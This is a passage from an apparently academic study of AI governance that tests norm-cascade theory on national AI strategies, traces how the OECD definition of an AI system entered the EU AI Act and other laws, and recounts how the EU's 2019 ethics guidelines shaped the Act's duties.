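Finnemore and Sikkink derived the one-third threshold from cases in which adopting a norm demanded a lot of a state. A state that gave women the vote changed its electorate, and one that joined the landmine ban gave up a weapon. Other governments could learn from these decisions what a normal state was now prepared to do. Joining the OECD principles demands much less, since adherents to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) need only do their best to implement them. If joining is easy for enthusiastic and indifferent governments alike, an undecided government can learn very little from the number of members.

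Counting such cheap acceptance would also make a tipping point almost impossible to identify, because any well-attended summit could produce one overnight.

National AI strategies are a better test, because writing one takes officials time and usually commits the government to some spending. Faveri and Bhasin report that 49 of the 205 countries they searched had published a strategy by the end of 2020, and 68, almost exactly a third, by the end of 2022. If prediction 1 is right, adoption should have accelerated from 2023.

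| Period | New countries with a strategy | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 49 | 12 |
| 2021–2022 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 2023–2025 | 27 | 9 |

AI principles did not spread as a norm cascade, even though ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave every government a new reason to act. The figures may not be perfectly comparable, since the two earlier ones may use a different definition of a strategy. Some 30 more countries were also still writing their strategies at the end of 2025. But adoption of women's suffrage became roughly ten times faster after the threshold, and the increase for AI strategies was nowhere near that large.

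Comprehensive AI laws demand even more of governments, and their adoption remains well below the threshold. The EU's 27 members make up 14% of the UN's membership, and Yilma describes legislation outside Europe as "few and far between". On the available evidence, prediction 1 fails for strategies, and neither the OECD principles nor binding laws have spread far enough for us to test it.

### Why principles may not change practice

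Even a completed cascade might have made little difference to how companies build AI. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but he identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe duties to them, while developers mostly answer to an employer. Medicine has a long professional tradition that defines good practice. It also has tested methods for turning principles into decisions. Doctors who violate its standards can lose their licence or face a lawsuit.

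This fits norm theory, in which professional training is one of the main causes of internalisation. Without an equivalent profession, AI principles have no obvious way to become habits. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites Mittelstadt's judgement that there is little evidence that principles have meaningfully changed the design of AI systems. Most of the principles were less than three years old when he wrote, so the lack of evidence was unsurprising. It is more worrying that a paper written six years later still relied on his assessment.

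The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), goes further and argues that additional principles can do harm. He compares declarations to money, which buys less per unit if a central bank issues more of it without an increase in production. He says an initial declaration can settle an agenda and a second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, companies and officials have learned that declarations have no consequences. They keep signing, because signing is easy and refusing looks bad, but they change very little. Meanwhile, the public assumes that someone is in charge, and campaigners spend their limited time drafting more principles.

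Floridi doesn't reject all soft law. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. He offers four signs that a text is iterative:

- It has an expiry date or a review mechanism.
- It is explicitly a step towards a binding instrument, with a timeline.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It creates monitoring or reporting obligations.

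He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though having all four doesn't guarantee success. He classes the UNESCO Recommendation as substitutive by all four measures and the OECD principles as arguably iterative, because the OECD has a peer review system and its principles influenced the EU's AI Act. His verdict on the Recommendation seems slightly too harsh, since UNESCO's constitution includes a reporting duty, but he is right that the Recommendation sets no timeline for a binding successor.

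Floridi's evidence for actual harm is weaker. He doesn't measure whether declarations have lost credibility. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful automated method to claim debts from welfare recipients, as a failure in a country that had adopted AI principles. But Robodebt began in 2016, three years before the OECD principles existed. His account of the technology industry also only partly supports his argument, because the EU passed binding laws after companies had produced ineffective codes of conduct for about fifteen years. Floridi attributes this to conditions that are mostly missing internationally, such as a dominant regulator and a clearly defined field. If he is right, the main obstacle is the absence of a legislator, and the number of declarations matters less.

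Others see more value in repetition, arguing that it gives legislators a vocabulary. Palladino's analysis gives this some support. Every document in his sample shared at least some themes with others, and he describes the result as a common lexicon, though not a common set of norms. Drafters who share a lexicon do not have to start by arguing over which subjects a law should cover. Floridi himself accepts that earlier principles shaped the AI Act and that decades of non-binding frameworks influenced the EU's data protection law. He has some inside knowledge of how principles shaped the Act, having been a member of the EU's expert group and led an earlier initiative that fed into the group's work.

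This defence is stronger for the first wave of principles than for later declarations. Jobin and colleagues found the main vocabulary already in place by 2019, so later texts did not create it, but they may have helped to spread it. The 2019 sample contained no documents issued by African countries, whereas Nigeria's 2024 strategy emphasises transparency and responsible data practices. Most African governments that have adopted the vocabulary have so far used it in strategies rather than laws.

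## How did the OECD principles enter national law?

The OECD's definition of an AI system has gone further into binding law than any of its AI principles. The definition comes before the principles in the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the formal text that contains both. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have repeated the definition almost word for word, while governments have mostly used the principles in strategies and guidelines.

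### From an expert group to the G20

The OECD began work on AI in 2016, and in May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to set up an expert group. The group had more than 50 members, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and technical bodies, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, which it approved in mid-March. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

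The current text from the OECD has five values-based principles:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- Those who develop, deploy or operate AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone whom its output harms enough information to challenge it.
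- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- The people and organisations behind a system should be accountable for its proper functioning, according to their roles.

Five further recommendations apply only to governments, which should invest in research, give people access to data and computing power, adapt their regulations so that trustworthy systems can move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries. Most of these recommendations are meant to promote AI rather than restrain it.

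In June 2019, G20 ministers copied the OECD's values and policy recommendations into an annex to their statement but left out its definitions. They said they supported the values but only took note of the recommendations. China, India and Russia thus endorsed the values without becoming adherents or joining the OECD's reporting system.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it replaced the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it changed the principles, adding references to misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. The 2024 revision also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. In its report on how adherents implemented the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) links this idea to discussions at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about losing control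 of AI.

### How the OECD monitors adherents

The OECD cannot punish an adherent that does nothing. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, the Recommendation does not explicitly govern compliance or regulatory oversight. The OECD relies mainly on a standard survey in which it invites national contact points, twice a year, to describe their AI policies, and it publishes the answers in a database. By January 2024 the database listed 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

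The 2024 report is the latest formal review of implementation. The OECD sent delegates a questionnaire for it, but only seventeen answered a question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and seven answered one about its risks. The OECD concluded that adherents have made progress on all ten principles and recommendations. The evidence is mostly examples, and the principles cannot have caused all of them. Under transparency, for instance, the OECD lists France's Digital Republic Law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which both date from 2016, three years before the Recommendation.

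The next such report isn't due until 2029, and after that the OECD must produce one only every ten years. In the meantime, the OECD has an index, which it presents as a way to measure national AI capabilities and track implementation (OECD, 2026). According to an OECD summary, the index focuses on the five policy recommendations. That choice is understandable, since research spending is easier to measure than respect for human dignity, but it means the values are monitored less systematically.

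The number of adherents has grown slowly, from 42 in May 2019 to 46 by July 2021. The OECD (2024) announced 47 in May 2024, including the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The 2019 version defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A separate sentence added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

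The US Congress was the first to copy this version. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which mainly organises federal research, uses the OECD's main sentence almost word for word, but to define "artificial intelligence" rather than an AI system. It drops the sentence on autonomy and adds a description of how the technology works that ends "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". Those words also came from the OECD, whose 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* included them in the expert group's account of AI.

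Later laws follow the 2023 version, which the table compares with Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, Article 2 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that train the most capable models. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" instead of a system.

| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | AI Act | Convention | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
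| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Copied | Copied | Changed to "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Inference | Absent | "infers, from the input it receives" | Copied | Copied | Copied, with "infer" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | Copied | Copied | Keeps "outputs", drops the examples |
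| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Copied | Changed to "may influence" | Copied |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Keeps the 2019 wording, in the main sentence | Copied | Reworded, in the main sentence |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Changed to "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Copied | Dropped |

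The Council of Europe's AI convention copies the OECD's definition of an AI system most closely. In the OECD's text, a separate sentence says that AI systems differ in their autonomy. The EU's AI Act moves autonomy into the main sentence of the definition, which makes it part of the test for whether the law applies. Under the Act's preamble, a system must have some independence from human involvement, and systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules written by people are excluded. Two texts with nearly the same definition can therefore cover different products, and the European Commission had to issue guidelines in February 2025 on what counts as an AI system.

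California's SB 53 combines two sources in its definition of AI. The phrase "engineered or machine-based system" comes from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. The institute had adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard, ISO/IEC 22989. In policy transfer terms, SB 53 is an example of synthesis, whereas the convention is an example of copying.

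### Who copied whom?

The OECD adopted its new definition on 8 November 2023. A month later, EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act, with a definition that eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* describes as aligned with the OECD's approach. Some of the OECD's new wording had already appeared in drafts by EU institutions, which had been rewriting the definition for more than two years, so the order of the two dates doesn't show that the EU copied the OECD.

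The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 borrowed the phrase about human-defined objectives from the OECD. It defined AI as software built with certain listed techniques, and it listed "content" among the outputs, which the OECD's definition did not include until 2023. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a version in which a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives from inputs that people or machines provide. The OECD added both inference and input to its definition eleven months later, although its expert group had referred to them in 2019.

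The European Parliament's negotiators settled on their own definition of AI in March 2023. Several political groups and sectoral organisations had asked for alignment with the OECD, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. But the text in Akin Gump's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023) refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments, where the OECD's definition at the time had "human-defined" objectives and "real" environments. The OECD's digital policy committee approved a draft with both changes on 16 October 2023.

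The OECD's stated reasons for revising its definition support the idea that influence ran both ways. It changed "real" to "physical" for clarity and for "alignment with other international processes". It doesn't name those processes, but the AI Act negotiations are an obvious candidate. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD revised the definition expecting the EU to use it. CR-online, in *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, also expected the EU to adopt it.

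This doesn't prove that the Parliament invented the two phrases. Its negotiators may have seen early OECD drafts, since the EU takes part in the OECD's work and 22 of the EU's 27 member states are OECD members. Officials had many chances to carry wording in either direction. The Council of Europe worked just as closely with the OECD. According to the OECD, the convention, finalised in mid-March 2024, also used a revised definition of an AI system's lifecycle that OECD ministers did not adopt until May.

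### Applying the attribution test

The definition passes the attribution test more clearly than the disclosure duty in Article 50 does. The shared wording is long and unusual, and the convention's explanatory report names the OECD's November 2023 definition as its source. The AI Act's preamble refers only to alignment with international organisations working on AI, but press reports from 2023 identify the OECD. The evidence on shared drafters shows that some of the same governments were involved, but not the same individuals. The most plausible alternative source is ISO/IEC 22989, which also mentions content and human-defined objectives, but it cannot explain the final text because it contains nothing about implicit objectives or inferring from input.

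The definition also supports prediction 5, that borrowing leaves traces in the text. This is an easy test, however, because anyone looking for an example of transfer would choose this one for its matching words. A harder test is to start with a claim of borrowing and then look for traces. The OECD describes the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation as based on the OECD principles. The white paper's principles include "safety, security and robustness", "transparency and explainability", and accountability, which are close to the OECD's headings. This also supports prediction 5, although the UK's principles were voluntary.

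Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is a less useful test of the OECD principles' influence, because it is hard to tell which parts of the bill came from them. The government said in a paper that the bill was aligned with the principles, but also with the EU's draft AI Act and the American risk management framework. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

### Why the definition travelled further than the values

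Every AI law has to state what it covers, and drafters could use the OECD's definition regardless of the duties they imposed. A value like fairness is much harder to use, because someone still has to decide who must do what, and what happens if they don't. Adherents told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures. According to a June 2026 post on the OECD's website introducing a policy toolkit, the hardest part is usually finding concrete examples of how others made principles work, rather than agreeing on the principles.

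Precision only partly explains why the definition entered law. The definition is more specific than "AI should be fair", but it leaves open how much inference or autonomy a system needs to count as AI. If lawmakers had mainly wanted precision, they might have preferred the Commission's 2021 list of techniques, which EU negotiators abandoned. Unlike a list, a general definition can also cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. The OECD definition had the advantage of being ready to use while leaving some room for interpretation.

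Trade was another reason to adopt the OECD's definition of AI. A company that sells the same software in several countries has to work out whether it counts as AI in each one, and a common definition makes that easier. Oralytics' *EU AI Act adopts OECD Definition of AI* (2023) reports that the European Parliament aligned its definition with the OECD's for legal certainty and harmonisation. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes shared definitions as the basis for national rules that may differ without conflicting. The benefit is limited, though, because countries that share a definition can still require entirely different things of the company.

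A definition is also politically easy to adopt if governments can use it for opposite purposes. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI took its definition of AI from the 2020 Act. So did President Trump's January 2025 order, which aimed to remove what it called barriers to American leadership in AI. Neither president had to accept the OECD's view of fairness or accountability to use its definition.

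This explains the American case better than the European one. The AI Act's definition determines which companies have legal duties, so its breadth could matter a great deal to them. The requests that the Parliament received show that people cared about the wording. The OECD's text may plausibly have appealed to European legislators because it was a compromise that none of the competing groups had written, but the press reports don't establish this.

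### What remains unproved about the values

The OECD argues that countries have begun to codify its principles in binding laws, but its examples show more clearly how the principles influenced soft law. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them in their national strategies, Denmark and Ireland used them in public-sector guidelines, and Israel used them in a draft policy that adopted non-binding ethical principles. When the OECD specifies what the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention borrowed, it names definitions.

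The values may still have influenced the duties in those laws. For example, the OECD's transparency principle includes the idea behind Article 50(1), that people should know when they are interacting with AI. But the EU's expert group, which the AI Act's preamble cites, published the same idea a month before OECD ministers adopted the principles. The OECD's committee had already approved its draft in March, so each body could have included the idea without seeing the other's final text. We therefore can't tell from the similarity which of them, if either, led to the duty.

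In one case, there is better evidence that the EU influenced the OECD. The OECD's 2024 report recommended adding privacy to the heading of the human rights principle, partly to match the priorities in the draft AI Act, and the OECD made the change that May. Someone comparing the two texts later could easily conclude that the OECD had influenced the EU.

The attribution test also somewhat understates how much governments borrow the values. A definition is useful to copy only if its wording stays much the same, so copying is easy to detect. But governments are supposed to adapt the values, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* presents this flexibility as a reason for keeping the principles non-binding. The more a government adapts the values to its own legal system, the less evidence of borrowing remains in the text.

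Stronger evidence would have to come from outside the final texts. Drafting records might show that legislators added or changed a duty because of the OECD principles. Researchers could also compare adherents with similar countries that did not join, to see whether adherents were more likely to pass particular protections after 2019.

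## How did the EU turn ethics guidelines into the AI Act?

The OECD supplied the AI Act's definition of AI, but most of the Act's duties took shape inside the EU between 2017 and 2024. The ethics guidelines of April 2019 were an early step, and several of the duties cover the same subjects. The European Commission, which wrote the first draft of the Act, also had decades of experience regulating products such as toys and medical devices, and parts of the Act closely resemble the older laws on those products.

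### From robots to an AI strategy

The European Parliament can't propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In February 2017 it asked for civil law rules on robotics, in a resolution that its legal affairs committee had drafted. Much of it dealt with who should pay when a robot causes damage. An annex set out a code of conduct for robotics engineers with four principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The resolution is best known for suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law, a status the Commission never proposed.

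Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that national leaders had invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI. The Commission responded in April 2018 with a strategy instead of a bill. The strategy aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. For the ethical part, the Commission decided to appoint outside experts. Other bodies were already publishing principles, and it wanted a single European text that went further and gave developers practical guidance.

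### The expert group and its guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, or AI HLEG, first met in June 2018. The Commission asked its 52 members, who came from 28 countries, to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. According to slides by Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, 23 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

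The experts wrote the guidelines, with help from Commission staff. They started from a statement by an older Commission advisory body on ethics and had six months to produce a first version. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December and drew more than 500 comments in six weeks.

The group changed the draft before publishing the final text on 8 April 2019. The draft had the four principles of the 2017 robotics code plus a fifth, "explicability", which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and who answers for it. The final version dropped the principle of doing good, which Smuha lists among the most controversial points. The group also reduced the ten practical requirements to seven. It merged eight of the ten into four, combining robustness with safety and privacy with data governance, for example. It kept transparency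 and accountability as they were and added societal and environmental well-being as a requirement.

The group also tried to separate ethics from law. Some commenters thought the draft confused the two, and a few suspected it was meant to head off regulation. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the final version defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but covers only the last two. Larsson points out in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* that the legal and ethical parts still overlap, because two of the seven requirements concern privacy and discrimination, which EU law already regulated.

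The guidelines end with a long list of questions that a company can use to check whether it meets each requirement. The Commission welcomed the guidelines in an official communication on the day they appeared. Smuha notes that this is rare for a report by one of the Commission's roughly 700 expert groups.

### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger's main complaint was that the group had dropped its red lines, meaning uses of AI that would be unacceptable whatever their benefits. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of listing them. Metzinger and Bergmann held workshops and proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

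The list weakened in stages. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* describes a leaked early draft with a section of "Red Lines", uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft the group published in December, the section was called "critical concerns" and included a note that members disagreed about how far these uses raised concerns. The final version uses neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

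Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger considered this an example of ethics washing, which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he also accused technology companies of funding academic ethics research for the same purpose. He still thought the guidelines better than anything in China or the United States. In an opinion piece excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject.

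Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, gave a different account. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but all 52 signed, including Metzinger. On the most controversial points, she wrote, members often did not split into industry, academic and civil society camps. She also cited a passage in the final text under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and a system should not go ahead in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

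Smuha is probably right about one part of the dispute. The December draft had a section on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness and AI that could improve itself without supervision. According to Klöver and Fanta, the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if those concerns stayed in. The group reduced the section to a footnote.

Her reply is weaker on the list of unacceptable uses. Her two examples of divisions that cut across the factions, artificial general intelligence and the principle of doing good, were not on Metzinger and Bergmann's list. Requiring consensus also stops a faction from forcing a passage in, but makes it fairly easy for a determined faction to get one taken out. The passage on trade-offs leaves each developer to decide when no trade-off is acceptable, whereas a red line would have settled that in advance. The accusation against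 industry still rests on the accounts of two members who lost the argument, so it is plausible but not well established.

Others wanted the Commission itself to take up the matter. Molavi (2019), replying directly to Smuha, argued for effective red lines and a focus on law enforcement. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* urged the Commission to decide where Europe's red lines were.

### The White Paper

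In June 2019, within three months of issuing its voluntary guidance, the group published a second document proposing that parts of that guidance become law. Klöver and Fanta had reported that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl would share responsibility for drafting it, and that Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws. Yet the group asked the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns". It also asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and checks before use for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

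The political decision to legislate came from Ursula von der Leyen. In July 2019, as the candidate for Commission president, she promised to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020, within that period, the Commission published a White Paper, which sets out options for consultation, rather than draft legislation.

The Commission then took over the drafting and made two important changes. First, it proposed duties only for high-risk uses, whereas the guidelines applied to all AI systems. To count as high-risk, a use had to be in a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and be likely to create significant risks. Second, the Commission replaced the seven requirements with a shorter list of possible legal duties, covering training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote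 biometric identification.

Larsson thinks the guidelines had a clear impact on the White Paper. More than 350 organisations tested the guidelines' list of questions in the second half of 2019, and the Commission promised to take their feedback into account. It also concluded that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight, three subjects from the guidelines. The list stayed voluntary. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes the final version, from July 2020, as a checklist that developers can use to assess themselves.

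Two members of the expert group, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, disagreed. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. According to a summary by Peschl, they also found the ethical dimension almost absent, although they approved of the emphasis on trustworthiness. Both views can be right, because the Commission kept many of the subjects in the guidelines but left out most of the moral reasoning, which is hard to write into a law.

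### Burri's analysis of the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, replaced the White Paper's two-part test for high-risk AI with lists of products and uses. A system was high-risk if it was one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, or if it served a listed purpose such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The proposal also banned a few practices and required that people using some other systems, such as chatbots, be told they were dealing with AI.

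The international lawyer Thomas Burri used this proposal to study what he calls norm diffusion, in which norms form outside treaties and spread into domestic law without states planning it. He sorted the duties on high-risk systems into four groups and looked for earlier versions of each in ethics documents.

The first group concerns data. Article 10 required providers to examine their data for possible bias and gaps, and to use data that was relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. Burri found the concern with bias in a charter by the engineers' association IEEE, in principles for computing professionals, and in the Montreal and Toronto declarations. But those texts mostly told developers to avoid bias and discrimination, and covered the handling of data in far less detail than Article 10.

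The second group of duties covers transparency. Under Article 13, organisations using a system had to be able to interpret its output, and the provider had to tell them about its capabilities and limitations. Burri again traces these duties to the IEEE charter, and also to the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and entrepreneurs drew up in 2017. He does the same for the third group, the Article 15 duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which resemble earlier calls for safety and the prevention of misuse.

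The fourth group is procedural. It includes a risk-management system, technical documentation, registration in a public database, and an assessment of whether the AI system conforms to the law. Burri found few precedents for these requirements in ethics documents. Some had recommended logs, but according to Burri none had recommended comprehensive risk management, and the idea of scaling duties to risk was also largely missing. He argues that this is because ethics mostly concerns what is right, while procedures concern how to put it into effect.

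Burri also argues that the proposal kept some of the softness of ethics even though it would be binding. It required providers to manage their data rather than prohibiting discrimination directly. It required systems to be interpretable but gave people no right to an explanation. In most cases, the provider would carry out the conformity assessment itself. Above all, Article 9 required providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk was "judged acceptable", without specifying what was acceptable. This gave providers a lot of freedom, although Burri notes that a court might reject their judgement after someone is harmed. He also doubts whether individuals could sue over a breach of such procedural duties. He thinks some of this vagueness is inevitable in a single law that covers every kind of AI.

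Although he thought the proposal was weak in some respects, he expected its high-risk duties to affect other systems too, because developers of ordinary image-recognition software have to allow for someone later using it to recognise faces.

Burri's tracing relies mainly on resemblance, but there is better evidence for the influence of the expert group's guidelines. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from those guidelines, which organisations had tested. Burri's fourth group is also too broad. It includes human oversight, which was part of the first of the guidelines' seven requirements. The OECD principles of 2019 did ask for systematic risk management at every phase of a system's life, though Burri might class those principles as international soft law.

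### Product-safety law and data protection

A rival explanation is that the Act's form comes from EU product-safety law. Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many products in much the same way. A law states essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks that the product conforms, sometimes with an independent assessor, and then attaches the CE mark. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order their withdrawal. The AI Act follows this model at every step.

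The wording of Article 9 shows that its risk-management duty came from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a device's life, "requiring regular systematic updating", and the 2021 proposal used both phrases for AI. The regulation also requires manufacturers to ensure that the risk remaining from each hazard, and overall, "is judged acceptable", the phrase Burri saw as a sign of ethical softness. The phrase came from a binding law on products such as pacemakers, so leaving the first judgement to the manufacturer is an established method in EU regulation. Burri's objection to the method may still be valid, since it is harder to say how much discrimination is acceptable than how often a device may fail.

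In policy transfer theory, a government can borrow from its own past in this way. The EU also had a legal reason to do so. It has no general power to legislate on ethics, but it can harmonise national rules for its single market, and it based the Act mainly on that power.

Product-safety law is a weaker explanation for what the duties cover. It would have led the Commission to require accuracy, cybersecurity, documentation and instructions for use in any case. It gives much less reason to require checks for bias, or to treat harm to fundamental rights as a hazard alongside injury. The origin of the human oversight duty is less clear. The guidelines include questions about whether the developer has provided a "stop button or procedure" for aborting an operation safely, and about excessive reliance on a system's output. Article 14 addresses both, and mentions a "stop" button "or a similar procedure".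 EU machinery law has long required emergency stops, so the button alone is weak evidence that the Act drew on the guidelines, but the combination makes them a likely source.

Data protection law is another possible influence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, a month before the expert group first met, and other countries were already adopting similar rules. Smuha called the GDPR a major export product. Commenters on the draft guidelines wanted them to cover foreign companies whose systems affect people in Europe, as the GDPR does. Hopes of a commercial advantage also contributed. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, but could distinguish itself with ethically trustworthy products.

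The Act shares some features with the GDPR, such as reach beyond the EU's borders and fines based on a company's worldwide turnover. The GDPR's success probably made a second ambitious digital law easier to propose, though that is difficult to prove. But the GDPR was not the main model for the Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal gave people affected by AI no enforceable rights like those in the GDPR, such as the right to complain to a regulator.

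### What the negotiators changed

From 2021 the Commission no longer controlled the text, because the Parliament and the Council of the EU both had to agree on it. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The two reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

The Parliament tried to apply the guidelines' principles to all AI. An article in its version would have required everyone covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven principles, all except accountability. For high-risk systems, meeting the law's detailed duties would have counted as compliance. The final Act has no such article. The principles appear in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, and in Recital 27, where lawmakers also ask people to apply them when possible in designing and using AI models. The negotiators added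 Recital 27 after the Commission had drafted the high-risk duties, so it is evidence that lawmakers still valued the guidelines in 2023, but not that the duties came from them.

The Parliament had more success with individual provisions. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and, for some high-risk systems, request an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Both provisions fill gaps that Burri noticed or that are apparent from the comparison with the GDPR. Public bodies and some private organisations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. The 2019 guidelines had recommended such an assessment, but the Commission left it out of its proposal.

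The negotiators also agreed that a system on the list of high-risk uses may be exempt from the duties if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Burri had complained that Article 9 left decisions to the provider, and this exemption adds another.

Most of the red lines removed from the guidelines later became law. The Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harmful treatment, whether by companies or governments. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. These bans are narrower than Metzinger's list, which had no exceptions for the police. Article 50's disclosure duty covers AI systems that operate in disguise. The Act doesn't cover autonomous weapons, because it doesn't apply to military systems.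 A majority could adopt the Act, so it didn't need the consent of 52 people.

### The seven requirements in the final Act

The table compares the guidelines' requirements with the Act as adopted in 2024. "Made binding" means that the main content of a requirement became a legal duty. In most cases the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed the duties for those systems.

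| Requirement in the guidelines | Main articles of the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26, 27 | Made binding. Providers must design for oversight, and users must assign competent people to it. |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Made binding. |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Narrowed. Article 10 covers the quality of data, while privacy remains mostly a matter for the GDPR. |
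| Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 50, 86 | Narrowed. Most information goes to organisations that use the system. The people affected get a notice or an explanation only in certain cases. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Narrowed. Checks for bias and accessibility are binding. Diverse teams and public participation are left to Article 95 codes. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Left to voluntary codes, apart from some documentation of energy use for general-purpose models. |
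| Accountability | 17, 43, 72, 73, 85 | Narrowed. Providers must manage quality and report serious incidents, but most assess themselves, and the Act creates no right to compensation. |

The requirements that became most fully binding are those an engineer can test or document. Robustness also had a close equivalent in product law that drafters could adapt. Well-being had neither advantage, and it is hard to say what a company would have to do to benefit society or which authority could check.

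Nearly all seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines remain voluntary for systems that are not high-risk. Article 95 encourages companies to apply the high-risk duties to these systems through codes of conduct. A music recommender therefore has roughly the same status under the Act as it had under the guidelines, unless it uses a banned practice or triggers a disclosure duty.

### Why the rules on general-purpose models came from elsewhere

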